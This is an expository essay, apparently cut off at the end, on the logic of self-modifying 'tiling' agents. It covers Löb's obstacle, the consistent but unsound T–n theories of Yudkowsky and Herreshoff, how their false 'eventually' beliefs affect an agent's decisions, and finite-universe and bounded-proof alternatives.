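# Does unsoundness at nonstandard depths matter for real self-modifying agents?

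## How do agents come to trust their successors, and where does the hidden error enter?

A self-modifying agent is a program that can rewrite its own code or build another program to carry on its work. Each new version can do the same, so one initial design may lead to a long line of successors, and whoever built the first agent would like the whole line to keep serving that agent's goal. One strict approach is to let an agent build a successor only if it has proved mathematically that the successor will act well. Around 2013, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley studied designs of this kind, which they call tiling agents because each agent lays down another much like itself.

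The best-known design comes from a 2013 MIRI paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* describes an endless sequence of agents, each of which can prove its successor trustworthy and none of which ever proves a contradiction. But the theory in which the first agent reasons also proves a false statement, that a number with a certain property exists. No ordinary number has this property. Any number that did would be larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest, and an agent that builds only finitely many successors will never reach it. Whether this error can harm such an agent is a harder question than it looks, and even stating it properly takes some logic, most of it from the 1930s.

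### Peano arithmetic and the numbers it cannot exclude

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual list of first-order axioms for the natural numbers. ("First-order" means, roughly, that "all" in an axiom can range over numbers but not over sets of numbers.) A few axioms govern adding one, addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction: if 0 has a property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every number has it. There are infinitely many of these, one for every property that a formula can express, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that checking whether a given sentence is one of them is a routine mechanical task. A machine can therefore check proofs in PA.

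PA is about numbers, but it can also express facts about proofs. Kurt Gödel gave every formula, and every finite list of formulas, a code number, so "x codes a proof of the formula that y codes" is an arithmetical relation between x and y. For any two particular numbers, PA can settle whether the relation holds, because checking it is a finite computation. Prov(φ) stands for "some number codes a proof of φ", which is true if a search for such a number eventually succeeds, with no bound on how long the search may take. Logicians call such statements Σ1, though "eventually" statements is a friendlier name. PA can prove any true one by exhibiting the number found, but it may have no way to refute a false one.

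A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is sound if it proves only statements that are true of the ordinary numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, but some consistent theories are not sound.

A consistent theory can have a false axiom. One example is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", or more exactly "some number codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians assume, this axiom is false, yet adding it to PA does not produce a contradiction. If it did, PA alone would refute the axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent theory that contains elementary arithmetic.

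For each ordinary number 0, 1, 2, and so on, the theory proves that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it also proves that some number does. The theory avoids contradiction because there is no particular number we can write down for which it proves both that the number codes such a proof and that it doesn't.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true, and every consistent first-order theory has one. A model of PA plus "PA is inconsistent" contains the standard numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It must also contain an element that satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". No standard number satisfies that formula, so the element must be a nonstandard number, meaning one that comes after all the standard numbers.

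PA cannot rule out nonstandard numbers, even without a false axiom. We can add to PA a new name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and c could stand for an ordinary number large enough to satisfy those axioms. The extended theory is therefore consistent, so it has a model, and in that model c is greater than every standard number.

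Suppose a program checks every proof in PA, one after another, and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. It will never halt. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" nevertheless proves that it halts, because every model of this theory contains something that satisfies the formula for "a complete run of this program, ending in a halt". That run has a nonstandard number of steps. A person who relied on this theory would hold a false belief about what the program will eventually do, and no observation at any particular time would refute it.

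### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent with a fallback action that its designers regard as safe, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component, the suggester, looks for a better action. With any action it proposes, it must supply a formal proof, in a fixed theory F, that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. If the proof is invalid or the suggester proposes nothing, the agent takes the fallback. The design is close to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only once it has a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

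The argument for building such an agent is that it never does worse than its fallback. It either takes the fallback or takes another action that F proves is at least as good. This argument assumes that F is sound, meaning that what F proves is true.

Now suppose the agent is considering whether to build a successor of the same design, which will check its proofs in a theory F′. Building a successor is an action like any other, so the agent needs a proof in F that the action is a good one. It can't get this proof by working out in advance everything the successor will do, since the point of building the successor is to find plans that the agent hasn't found. But the agent can read the successor's code and prove in F that, whatever the successor observes, it will either take its own fallback or take an action for which it has found a proof in F′ that the action is at least as good.

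At this point the builder would like to repeat, inside F, the short argument that persuaded its own designers. Grant that the successor's fallback is no worse than the builder's. If the successor takes its fallback, all is well. In the other case the builder gets as far as "F′ proves that this action is good" and stops. It wants "this action is good". To cross over, F must prove

if F′ proves φ, then φ

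where φ says of some action that it is good. The builder can't tell beforehand which actions will come up, so it needs this for all of them, and for other goals it will need it for other formulas. The collection of all these conditionals, one for each formula φ, is the soundness schema for F′. (Logicians call it a reflection principle. Where φ contains a variable, such as one that ranges over possible actions, the version that agents need covers every value of the variable at once.) It has to be a schema because no single sentence will do the job. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, the language of arithmetic contains no formula that picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and so no way to say in one breath that everything F′ proves is true.

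Throughout the literature on tiling, "trust" means the ability to prove formally that the conclusions of later agents will be true. It doesn't refer to attitudes or track records. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the discussion took place, explains the term this way.

### Löb's theorem

If the successor uses the same theory as its builder, F′ = F, then F cannot prove the soundness schema. This is unfortunate because F is the natural choice for the successor. The builder has relied on F all along, so it seems unreasonable to forbid the successor to do the same.

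The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let F be a theory with enough arithmetic in it, and A any sentence. Then F can prove that it is reliable about A, in the sense that "if F proves A, then A", only when F already proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose F proves the conditional but not A. Then F plus "not A" is consistent. This larger theory proves both the conditional and "not A", so it proves that F does not prove A. But "F does not prove A" is equivalent to "F plus 'not A' is consistent", so the larger theory proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem shows a consistent theory of this kind can't do.

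Suppose that F contains the soundness schema for itself, and let A be the sentence "this action is at least as good as the fallback". By Löb's theorem F then proves A, whatever the action is, including the worst one available. Fallenstein and Soares note the absurd result that F would prove the new fallback to be the worst of all possible policies. By the same argument F proves 0 = 1, so an agent that trusts its own theory in this sense reasons from an inconsistent theory and can justify anything. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent with a consistent theory, such as ordinary set theory, can't justify building even an exact copy of itself by this route. The obstacle is also useful, since an agent that trusts its successors too easily can end up putting off a task for ever. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still cites it as the serious difficulty for agents that act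 on proofs, and works with agents that maximise expected utility instead.

A simple way around this is for each successor to use a weaker theory than its builder. Call ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, level 0, and form each next level by adding the soundness schema for the level below. An agent at level 7 can approve a successor at level 6, which can approve one at level 5, and so on, but after seven rewrites the sequence ends at plain ZFC. Starting at level 7,000 only delays the end. Starting at an infinite level doesn't prevent it either, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers logicians use to continue counting past the finite) is finite. For example, the first step down from the lowest infinite level leads to a finite one.

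Each successor is also weaker at mathematics than the agent that built it. Goodstein's theorem, for instance, says that a certain kind of number sequence always ends at 0, whatever number it starts from. PA proves this for each particular starting number, but it doesn't prove the general statement that covers all of them. PA plus the soundness schema for PA does, so an agent that uses this stronger theory and gives its successor only PA builds a successor that can't prove Goodstein's theorem.

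### A descent with no bottom

A better arrangement would be an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound and none falls below a fixed strength. The obvious attempt is to let U0 be PA plus the soundness schema for U1, let U1 be PA plus the soundness schema for U2, and so on. This definition is legitimate, although it looks circular because each theory is defined in terms of the next and there is no last one to begin from. *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, Stiennon's write-up of work that Will Sawin did with help from Benja Fallenstein, shows that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this sort, if theories with the same theorems count as the same.

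Every theory in this infinite sequence is inconsistent, and therefore useless, because it proves everything. The definition requires each theory to be PA plus the soundness of the next, and PA plus the soundness of an inconsistent theory is inconsistent. A sequence of inconsistent theories therefore fits the definition, and since only one sequence fits, this is the one the attempt has produced.

A more concrete argument leads to the same conclusion. U0 and U1 have the same form except for their numbering, so raising every index in a U0 proof by one gives a U1 proof, and U0 can prove that this always works. Let φ be a statement that mentions no index. U0 proves that if U0 proves φ, then U1 proves φ, and also that if U1 proves φ, then φ is true. U0 therefore proves the soundness schema for its own proofs of such statements. One of these statements is 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem U0 proves 0 =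 1 and is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repair is to put a condition on the axiom. Let ZF be Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice and is far stronger than PA. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". Take a base theory T, for which PA will do. Then T–n (read "T minus n") is T together with all the axioms of the form

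if ψ(n), then: if T–(n+1) proves φ, then φ

one for each formula φ. The first agent reasons in T–0, its successor in T–1, the next in T–2. The number n is the depth of the theory, and counts how many successors down the line it sits.

ψ(n) is used for its logical behaviour, and its subject matter has nothing to do with agents or their goals. For any particular n, checking ψ(n) is mechanical. One decodes n and checks whether the result is a correct derivation of a contradiction from the axioms of ZF. If ZF is consistent, the check never finds such a derivation, and PA can turn each check into a proof of ψ(n). T–0 therefore proves ψ(0), which removes the condition and gives it the full soundness schema for T–1. In the same way, T–1 proves ψ(1) and gets the schema for T–2, and T–1,000,000 proves ψ(1,000,000) and gets the schema for the theory after it. Every agent can license the next, and every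 theory in the sequence contains all of T, so the agents' theories never become weaker than T.

PA cannot prove "For all n, ψ(n)", because that statement means that ZF is consistent. ZF proves everything that PA proves, so if PA proved the consistency of ZF, ZF would prove it too, and by Gödel's second theorem ZF would be inconsistent, contrary to assumption. So although PA has a proof of ψ(n) for each n, it has no single proof that covers every n.

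This gap disables the trick with the indices. Raising the indices in a T–0 proof by one turns ψ(0) into ψ(1), ψ(1) into ψ(2), and so on. To show that every proof survives the change, T–0 would need all the conditions together, but it has them only one at a time.

The failure of one argument for inconsistency doesn't rule out others, so the theories need a proof that they are consistent. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives one for a closely related sequence, and it carries over. The proof works inside ZF and temporarily assumes that ZF is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. PA can verify that ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of T–n all have a false "if" clause and T–n is just PA. One step up, the condition holds, so T–(n–1) is PA plus the soundness of PA. Each theory above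 that, up to T–0, adds the soundness of the one below it. The whole sequence down to n is therefore a finite tower of the harmless kind, and ZF proves that such towers are consistent.

So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T–0 is consistent", and therefore also the contrapositive, "if T–0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If T–0 were inconsistent, ZF could verify the derivation of a contradiction in it and so prove its own consistency, which would make ZF inconsistent. Hence if ZF is consistent, so is T–0. The later theories are then consistent too, because an inconsistency in any T–(n+1) would make T–n inconsistent, and so on up to T–0. This is because T–n would verify the contradiction in T–(n+1) while also proving that T–(n+1) has none.

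T–0 proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which is the false statement mentioned at the start. This n can't be a standard number, because T–0 proves ψ(n) for each of those. So in every model of T–0, ψ first fails at some nonstandard number d. Inside the model, the theories form a finite tower d levels deep with plain PA at the bottom, like the tower assumed in the argument above.

At depth 0, depth 1,000,000, and every other depth that a line of agents could reach by building one successor after another, the theory in use proves the next theory sound. The design is still unsound at nonstandard depths, in the sense that T–0 also proves that the condition for this trust fails at some depth.

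## Which of such an agent's beliefs are false?

Such an agent acts on what its theory proves, so we can count all the theory's theorems as its beliefs, including those it has not yet proved. Its false beliefs are then the false theorems. For the first agent in the line, the obvious false belief is "some n fails ψ", which amounts to "ZF is inconsistent". This is false if ZF is consistent, which we already had to assume to show that T–0 is consistent.

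This belief follows from the agent's trust in its successors and was not added as an axiom. The derivation shows that a better choice of ψ would not have avoided the problem.

### Why T–0 proves that ZF is inconsistent

Let A be the statement "every n satisfies ψ", which means that ZF is consistent. The claim is that T–0 proves "not A".

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prove this result by raising the indices again. They first add A to T–0 as an extra axiom, which supplies all the conditions at once. Raising the indices then turns every T–0 proof into a T–1 proof, which brings back the contradiction that made the unconditional sequence inconsistent. Since adding A to T–0 produces a contradiction, T–0 refutes A.

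In his 2013 note on the procrastination paradox (a task put off forever), Yudkowsky questioned the step that raises the indices. It isn't obvious that PA can map every T–0 proof to a T–1 proof. A T–0 proof may combine an axiom about T–1 with ordinary arithmetic about the number 1, and when the axiom's index is raised to 2, the two parts may no longer form a valid proof. Yudkowsky turned instead to a more general theorem, that no computable sequence of this kind can consist of sound theories.

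For T–0 there is also a direct argument that doesn't map proofs. Take PA as the base theory, and let B be the statement "for every n, T–n refutes A". B covers every T–n because the claim is easier to prove for all the theories together than for T–0 alone.

Suppose PA plus A proves B, and let n be any number. T–n contains PA, so T–n plus A also proves B, and hence proves "T–(n+1) refutes A". A implies ψ(n), and given ψ(n), T–n has the full soundness schema for T–(n+1), one instance of which is "if T–(n+1) proves 'not A', then not A". So T–n plus A proves "not A". A theory that proves "not A" from A also proves it without assuming A, so T–n refutes A. Since n was arbitrary, B is true.

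That argument only manipulates finite proofs, so PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves "if PA plus A proves B, then B". By Löb's theorem, PA plus A does prove B. Our temporary assumption therefore holds, and so does its consequence that every T–n refutes A. This includes T–0 and the theory of every later agent, so no successor will ever correct the mistake.

The argument doesn't depend on what ψ means. Suppose ψ(n) were instead "the Goodstein sequence that starts from n ends at 0". PA proves this for each n without proving it for all n at once, which seems to be what the design needs. By the same argument, T–0 would prove that some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0. But T–0 would also prove that PA is sound, and from that it would derive Goodstein's theorem, that they all reach 0, so this T–0 is inconsistent. If ψ is true of every number, T–0 will prove that it isn't, and the best we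 can hope for is that T–0 doesn't also prove that it is. The consistency of ZF is a good choice because T–0 can't prove it.

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) presents a nearly identical sequence, credited to the logician Albert Visser. Visser's condition at depth n covers every number up to n, so a single failure would also switch off trust at all later depths. Visser's theories have the same flaw. They are consistent but not "1-consistent", meaning that they prove a false "eventually" statement.

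### What a consistent theory cannot get wrong

T–0 proves the false statement "ZF is inconsistent" and everything that follows from it, but its false theorems are confined to statements of certain logical forms. The boundary is sharp and hardly depends on what the statements are about.

If a consistent theory S contains PA, then every "never" statement it proves, such as "this program never crashes", is true. Suppose S proves that a program never crashes, but the program does crash, say at step 4,012. PA can prove that it crashes by working through the first 4,012 steps, so S can prove it too. S then proves a contradiction, which is impossible because S is consistent.

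A theory of this kind is consistent if and only if every "never" statement it proves is true. This is the simplest case of a more general equivalence that Łełyk and Walsh record. Fallenstein calls the T–n theories consistent but unsound, and uses the same fact about checkable counterexamples to design a different sequence whose theories are sound.

Statements with an explicit time limit are safe for an even simpler reason. Running a program for 1,000 steps settles whether it crashes within the first 1,000 steps, and the run can be converted into a PA proof of the correct answer. A consistent extension of PA therefore can't prove the other answer. This holds for any limit. No physical agent could write out the proof for a limit of 10^100 steps, but the proof exists, and that is enough to keep T–0 from proving the opposite.

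The time limit has to be explicit. "Before the first n that fails ψ" is not enough, because no ordinary number fails ψ, even though T–0 proves that such an n exists. No finite run can therefore check everything that happens before then.

The argument fails for "eventually" statements. If S proves that a program eventually crashes but it never does, no single step exposes the error. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" has this kind of error. A consistent theory can therefore prove false "eventually" statements, and T–0 is one that does.

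T–0 proves every true "eventually" statement, because PA already does, but it also proves some false ones. Every "never" statement it proves is true, but it doesn't prove all the true ones, including the consistency of ZF. Suppose an agent uses T–0 to reason about a reactor, and its mathematical description of the reactor is accurate. If it proves that the reactor will never overheat, that is true, but if it proves that the reactor will eventually shut down, it may be mistaken. T–0 can also prove false statements of more complicated kinds, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", because they contain "eventually" statements.

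### Two false beliefs and some of their consequences

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff name two false beliefs that an agent using T–0 would have. One is about a machine that checks 0, then 1, then 2, and so on, and halts at the first number that codes a contradiction in ZF. The agent believes that the machine will halt, which is equivalent to believing that some n fails ψ.

The other false belief is that the agent's line of successors will end. If ψ fails at some depth d, then T–d is just PA. An agent at that depth can't prove that its successor's theory is sound, because that theory contains PA, and PA would then be proving its own soundness. The design forbids building a successor without such a proof, so the line stops. T–0 proves all of this, and also proves that such a d exists.

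The line never actually has to end, and for each depth, T–0 proves that the agent there can license a successor. The first agent expects its line to end even though it can rule out any particular depth as the end, and nothing that happens to its descendants will count against this belief.

Other errors follow from these. If ZF is inconsistent, so is every theory that extends it, so the agent also expects the machines that search for contradictions in ZFC, or in ZFC with further axioms, to halt. The agent is right about PA. T–0 proves that T–1 is sound, and T–1 contains PA, so T–0 proves that PA is consistent.

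An agent that believes ZF is inconsistent also believes that ZF proves every statement. Suppose a mathematician gives the agent a proof, in ZF, that a certain program never crashes. The agent can check each line and agree that the proof is correct. But it already believed that ZF proves both this claim and its negation, so it learns nothing about the program unless it can find a proof in its own theory. Most ordinary mathematics fits inside ZFC, so this agent would have trouble learning from other people's theorems.

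### Waiting for a machine that never halts

To see when these beliefs affect what an agent does, suppose it can wait beside the machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF. If the agent waits and the machine halts, the agent collects 100. If it walks away, it gains nothing and loses nothing. The machine will never halt, but T–0 proves that it will.

First suppose that waiting costs 1 per step of the machine. The agent can work through the first 100 steps and prove that the machine doesn't halt in any of them. The prize will therefore come at step 101 at the earliest, so the agent would spend at least 101 to collect 100. If it gave up partway, it would pay for the steps it waited and collect nothing. The agent therefore chooses not to wait at all, which is correct.

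The agent still believes the machine will halt. This false belief is harmless because the agent also has true beliefs about whether the machine halts within each explicit time limit, and with these costs one time limit is enough to decide the question.

If waiting is free, the agent may choose to wait, because T–0 proves that it will collect 100 if it waits, and it gets nothing by walking away. If it does wait, it waits for ever. After a million steps it can prove that the machine hasn't halted yet, but it can still prove that the machine will halt later, so it has no reason to change its mind.

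If the agent has no other option, it loses only time by waiting. But if it could get 5 for walking away, it gives up the 5 for a prize that never comes. The agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe would make this mistake if it reasoned in T–0 and its fallback were to take the 5. It would have a valid proof that waiting is at least as good as taking the 5, but its guarantee of never doing worse than the fallback would fail because T–0 isn't sound.

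When waiting carries a penalty, the need for a proof protects the agent. Suppose each step of waiting lowers the payoff by a millionth of a unit, and the agent can still get 5 by walking away. Waiting is worth it only if the machine halts within the first 95 million steps. The agent can turn the offer down without working through those steps, because it needs a proof to accept. "The machine halts within 95 million steps" is a false statement with an explicit limit, so T–0 has no proof of it and the agent keeps to its fallback.

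Losses from waiting lead the agent to take the alternative only if there is some explicit number of steps after which the prize, minus those losses, is worth less than the alternative. If the prize loses 1% of its remaining value at every step, then after 300 steps it is worth less than 5. The agent can prove that the machine won't halt by then, so it takes the 5. If instead the agent loses 1 at the first step, a half at the next, a quarter at the next, and so on, its total loss never reaches 2. It then believes that it will come out at least 98 ahead however long it waits, so it gives up the 5 and loses nearly 2 waiting for a prize it never gets.

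The agent can also lose money, not just time spent waiting. Suppose somebody sells tickets for 10 each, and each ticket pays 1,000 when the machine halts. If the agent doesn't care how late the money arrives, it will buy one ticket, or a hundred, and immediately be 10 poorer for each. Now suppose somebody offers the agent 10 in return for a promise to pay 1,000 if the machine ever halts. The agent will turn this down, even though it would never have to pay.

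A false belief of this kind changes an action when three conditions hold. The agent's choice must depend on whether something eventually happens, with no explicit limit on when. T–0 must wrongly prove that it does happen. And the agent must be unable to prove that, after some explicit number of steps, the event would be worth too little to affect the choice. If it could prove this, it would only need to know whether the event happens within those steps, and it gets such facts right.

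Few practical tasks depend on whether ZF is consistent, but an agent that builds successors has to reason about them, so the false belief about its offspring is harder to avoid. Suppose that the first agent can file a report itself, with a penalty of 1, or leave the job to whichever agent is last in the line. Each agent can tell whether it is the last by checking ψ at its own depth. T–0 proves that one of them will find that ψ fails and will file the report, so the first agent expects to avoid the penalty by leaving the job. If it doesn't matter how late the report arrives, the first agent leaves it. Each later agent finds that ψ holds and builds the next one, and no agent files the report.

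## Is the error harmless because only finitely many successors will ever be built?

In that example, nobody files the report because the line of agents never ends. Any real line of agents will end, since hardware fails, budgets run out, and eventually usable energy does too. A mistake about depths that no agent will reach may therefore seem harmless to an agent with a hundred successors, or even a trillion.

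This is a strong reply when stated carefully. Suppose the line stops after N successors, where N is an ordinary number. Every agent in it can check that the condition holds at its own depth, so none reaches the depth at which trust is supposed to fail. T–0 is also never wrong about what happens within an explicit time limit.

T–0's mistake is about all the depths taken together. Pruss (2025), writing about a related tower of theories, points out that in a model with nonstandard numbers, "finite" also covers nonstandard levels. T–0 can therefore prove that trust fails at some finite depth and still be right about every depth that agents reach.

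Even if only finitely many successors are ever built, the error can affect the first agent. The agent at depth k proves that T–(k+1) is sound, but T–(k+1) is unsound because, like T–0, it proves that ZF is inconsistent. The number that would witness this inconsistency is nonstandard, but the false sentence itself is short and has a proof of ordinary length, which the first agent can find. The finiteness argument establishes where the witness would have to be, but it doesn't follow that the error is confined there.

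Agents at ordinary depths can rely on their successors' "never" statements and on statements with an explicit time limit, but not on "eventually" statements. "Eventually" statements can cause problems even for an agent that has built no successor, such as the one that paid 10 for a ticket on the ZF machine.

### Would the world reveal the mistake?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested another defence, that any physical situation in which the false belief causes trouble should also show that ZF is consistent. The idea seems to be that believing "ZF is inconsistent" can hurt an agent only if something in the world, such as a machine that searches for a contradiction, depends on whether ZF is consistent. For the belief to harm the agent, the machine must run for ever without halting, and a world that contains such a run contains, in a sense, a demonstration that ZF is consistent.

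However, the demonstration is not complete at any particular time, and the loss can occur without it, since the ticket buyer is 10 poorer on the first day.

Even if the agent had the demonstration, it couldn't use it. T–0 proves that ZF is inconsistent, so adding "ZF is consistent" to T–0 produces a contradiction. To accept the correction, the agent would have to give up some of the axioms that let it trust its successors.

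Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not rely on this suggestion. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that announced their paper, Yudkowsky explains that he was interested in proof because small risks add up over a long series of self-modifications. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the agent's goals, the chance that a million rewrites will ruin them is about 63%. A finite line of successors can be long enough for this to matter. He argued that proofs have no such separate chance of failure at each step, provided that their axioms are true. Some of T–0's axioms are false, so it lacks this guarantee, and a guess about which physical situations will turn up is a weak substitute.

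In the same post, Yudkowsky answers the objection that real agents are always bounded by comparing the problem to chess. He says a description of how to play perfectly with infinite computing power is very far from a working chess computer, but anyone who can't give even that description is confused about the game. He grants that the comparison may not hold for self-modifying AI. A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a LessWrong post, suspected that the demand for an unbounded number of generations was a problem only for MIRI's framework, and proposed that each agent take its predecessor's reliability as an axiom. This works for trusting predecessors, because each agent's theory is then stronger than the one before, and there is always a stronger theory. But an agent that builds successors needs to trust the agents that come after it.

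Still, the commenter has a point about the number of generations. If the designers know that there will be at most N successors, they can start the first agent at level N of the ordinary tower that begins with ZFC. No theory in that tower proves anything false, provided ZFC is sound. Even a large N is short to write down, since 10^120 takes only 399 binary digits. Each successor gives up one level, which is a negligible loss out of 10^120. A known bound on the number of successors therefore allows a design with no false theorems, so finiteness is an odd reason to accept T–0.

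### A universe with at most 10^120 bits

A bolder version of the argument does without infinity altogether. Hibbard's 2014 paper *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* uses the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information, or 10^90 if we ignore gravity. Hibbard proposes that agents avoid the problems Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss by dropping PA.

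He fixes a last time step, finite sets of actions and observations, and programs with finite memory. For any limit on the size of the world, there are then only finitely many possible environments, histories, utility functions and agent programs. "For all x" becomes a long "and", "there is an x" becomes a long "or", and the theory reduces to propositional logic. Such a theory is consistent, complete (it proves or refutes every sentence in its language) and decidable (a mechanical procedure, here a truth table, determines which). Löb's theorem does not apply because the theory lacks the arithmetic that the theorem needs.

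A world with finitely many states can still run forever, as a blinking lamp might, so Hibbard is making a separate assumption that there is a last time step. The argument doesn't need that assumption if the world is deterministic. A world of 10^120 bits has 2^(10^120) states, and a deterministic world repeats itself once it returns to an earlier state, so anything that hasn't happened within 2^(10^120) steps never will.

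This limit is extreme, but it is explicit, and T–0 is right about explicit limits. An agent with an accurate description of such a world, including the limit, could keep T–0 despite its false theorem and never prove anything false about what will happen in that world. The benefit comes from knowing the limit, and the agent can know it without giving up PA.

A decidable statement can also be impractical to check. A memory of 400 bits, or 50 bytes, has about 2.6 × 10^120 states. Writing out "for all states of this memory" as a long "and", with one clause for each state, would take more bits than Hibbard's universe contains, so an agent could not verify even a very small program this way.

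It might look for a shorter proof. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, distinguishes theorems that merely have a proof from those with a feasible one, which a person could write down or a computer could check. For propositional logic, he cites Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow's theorem that some proof system gives every propositional truth a proof of polynomial length (at most some fixed power of the length of the statement) if and only if NP = coNP. Roughly, NP = coNP means that whenever short certificates exist for the "yes" answers to a problem, they also exist for the "no" answers. Most complexity theorists doubt that this is true. Pudlák also notes that in resolution, a common method in automated theorem proving, some simple truths have only exponentially long proofs.

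An agent that builds a better successor can't compute a truth table for the successor's behaviour. Hibbard himself observes that an agent with limited resources can't use them to work out what it would compute with greater resources. The agent therefore needs a short general argument that the successor will reason correctly, and arguments of that kind are the reason the soundness schema was introduced.

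The limit may also be too low, since the figure of 10^120 comes from current physics, which may be wrong. An agent whose theory allows too few states or too little time will be mistaken about ordinary events after its supposed last step. T–0 at least avoids this mistake. A higher limit reduces the risk but makes the truth tables even longer.

Hibbard thinks that inaccurate models of the world, limited memory and limited speed are more serious problems than the logical ones, and he doesn't claim that finite logic makes agents practical. His own agent judges self-improvements from past experience rather than by proof. It learns how its value estimates depend on its actions and computing resources, and uses this to predict what an upgrade would be worth. His example is chess, where an approximate relation between a program's search depth and its rating lets one predict how well an improved version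 will play before anyone builds it.

### What a limit on the length of proofs changes

One can also limit the proofs instead of the world. No real successor will write a proof longer than N symbols, for some large N, so perhaps the builder only needs to trust proofs up to that length.

In principle this removes the Löbian obstacle. Take any consistent theory F that contains PA, any sentence φ, and the conditional

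if F proves φ in at most N symbols, then φ

F can always prove that if φ has a proof in F of at most N symbols, then φ holds, even though this is a statement about F's own proofs. The method is to check every string of up to N symbols. If one of them is a proof of φ, then F proves φ and hence the conditional. If none is, F can prove that none is, and the conditional holds because its "if" clause is false. But this requires the builder to check everything the successor could write, and with an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are more than 10^120 strings of length 100.

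Much shorter proofs exist if the builder only wants to know that its theory proves no contradiction in N symbols or fewer. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2016) surveys the known results. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that a theory's own proof of this statement must be at least N^ε long, for some ε > 0 that depends on the theory. He asked whether polynomial length is enough, and Pudlák later proved that it is for a large class of theories, including PA and ZF.

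Friedman's lower bound adapts Gödel's argument. It uses a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has no proof of at most N symbols. This sentence is true, and any proof of it must be longer than N symbols. There is a short derivation of it from the statement that there are no short contradictions, so a proof of that statement can't be very short either.

The upper bound depends on PA's ability to define truth for formulas of limited complexity. The usual way to show that a theory is consistent is to define truth, check that the axioms are true, and check that each rule of inference preserves truth. By Tarski's theorem, PA can't define truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but a derivation of N symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, so a partial definition is enough.

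The bounds are close together for theories with finitely many axioms and a rule that lets one name an object with a given property and reason about it. The builder's proof then has a length between a constant times N/(log N)² and a constant times N. Vouching for a billion symbols of a successor's reasoning would therefore take between a million and a billion symbols, give or take constant factors. This is far shorter than an exhaustive search, but the proof still grows almost in proportion to the length of the reasoning it covers.

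A stronger theory allows a very short proof of the guarantee. If the builder's theory proves that the successor's theory is consistent, the builder only has to substitute N into this general theorem. The length of the proof then grows with the number of digits in N, and a billion has 30 binary digits. The agents in the T–n sequence can do this. Once an agent using T–k has checked ψ(k), it can prove that T–(k+1) is consistent, so for every N it has a short proof of the true statement that its successor will find no contradiction within N symbols.

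Trusting a successor whose theory is stronger than one's own seems to require much longer proofs. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T proves the consistency of S, then S has no polynomial-length proofs that T yields no contradiction within N symbols. A proof of this conjecture would imply P ≠ NP. However, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA does have polynomial-length proofs of this kind for one stronger theory, PA plus "slow consistency", a weakened form of the statement that PA is consistent.

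These results concern contradictions, but an agent also wants its successor's conclusions to be true. Pudlák defines a finite soundness principle, which says that a theory's short proofs of certain bounded statements have true conclusions. A short proof derives freedom from short contradictions from this principle, so the lower bounds essentially carry over. *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, raises a more philosophical worry about the polynomial bound. Anyone who finds a theory's proofs convincing presumably already accepts that the theory is consistent. A builder that doubted PA would therefore gain little from a PA proof that PA is safe up to N.

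One might hope to avoid paying for each limit separately by proving once and for all that F's short proofs are reliable, whatever the limit. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows what goes wrong. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. Suppose F has a single proof that, for all large k,

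if F proves p(k) in at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)

Then F proves p(k) for all large k. This is Löb's theorem with limits on the proofs. If F could establish such a conditional for every p, it would prove every p(k) for large k, whether true or false. The exhaustive search avoids this because it handles one limit at a time and takes longer than the proofs it certifies.

Critch uses the theorem to get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. If the limit is large enough, two FairBots playing each other both find such proofs and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The effect is welcome here, but it would let bad actions through in an agent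 that approves actions because it trusts its own short proofs.

### A game with a fixed number of rounds

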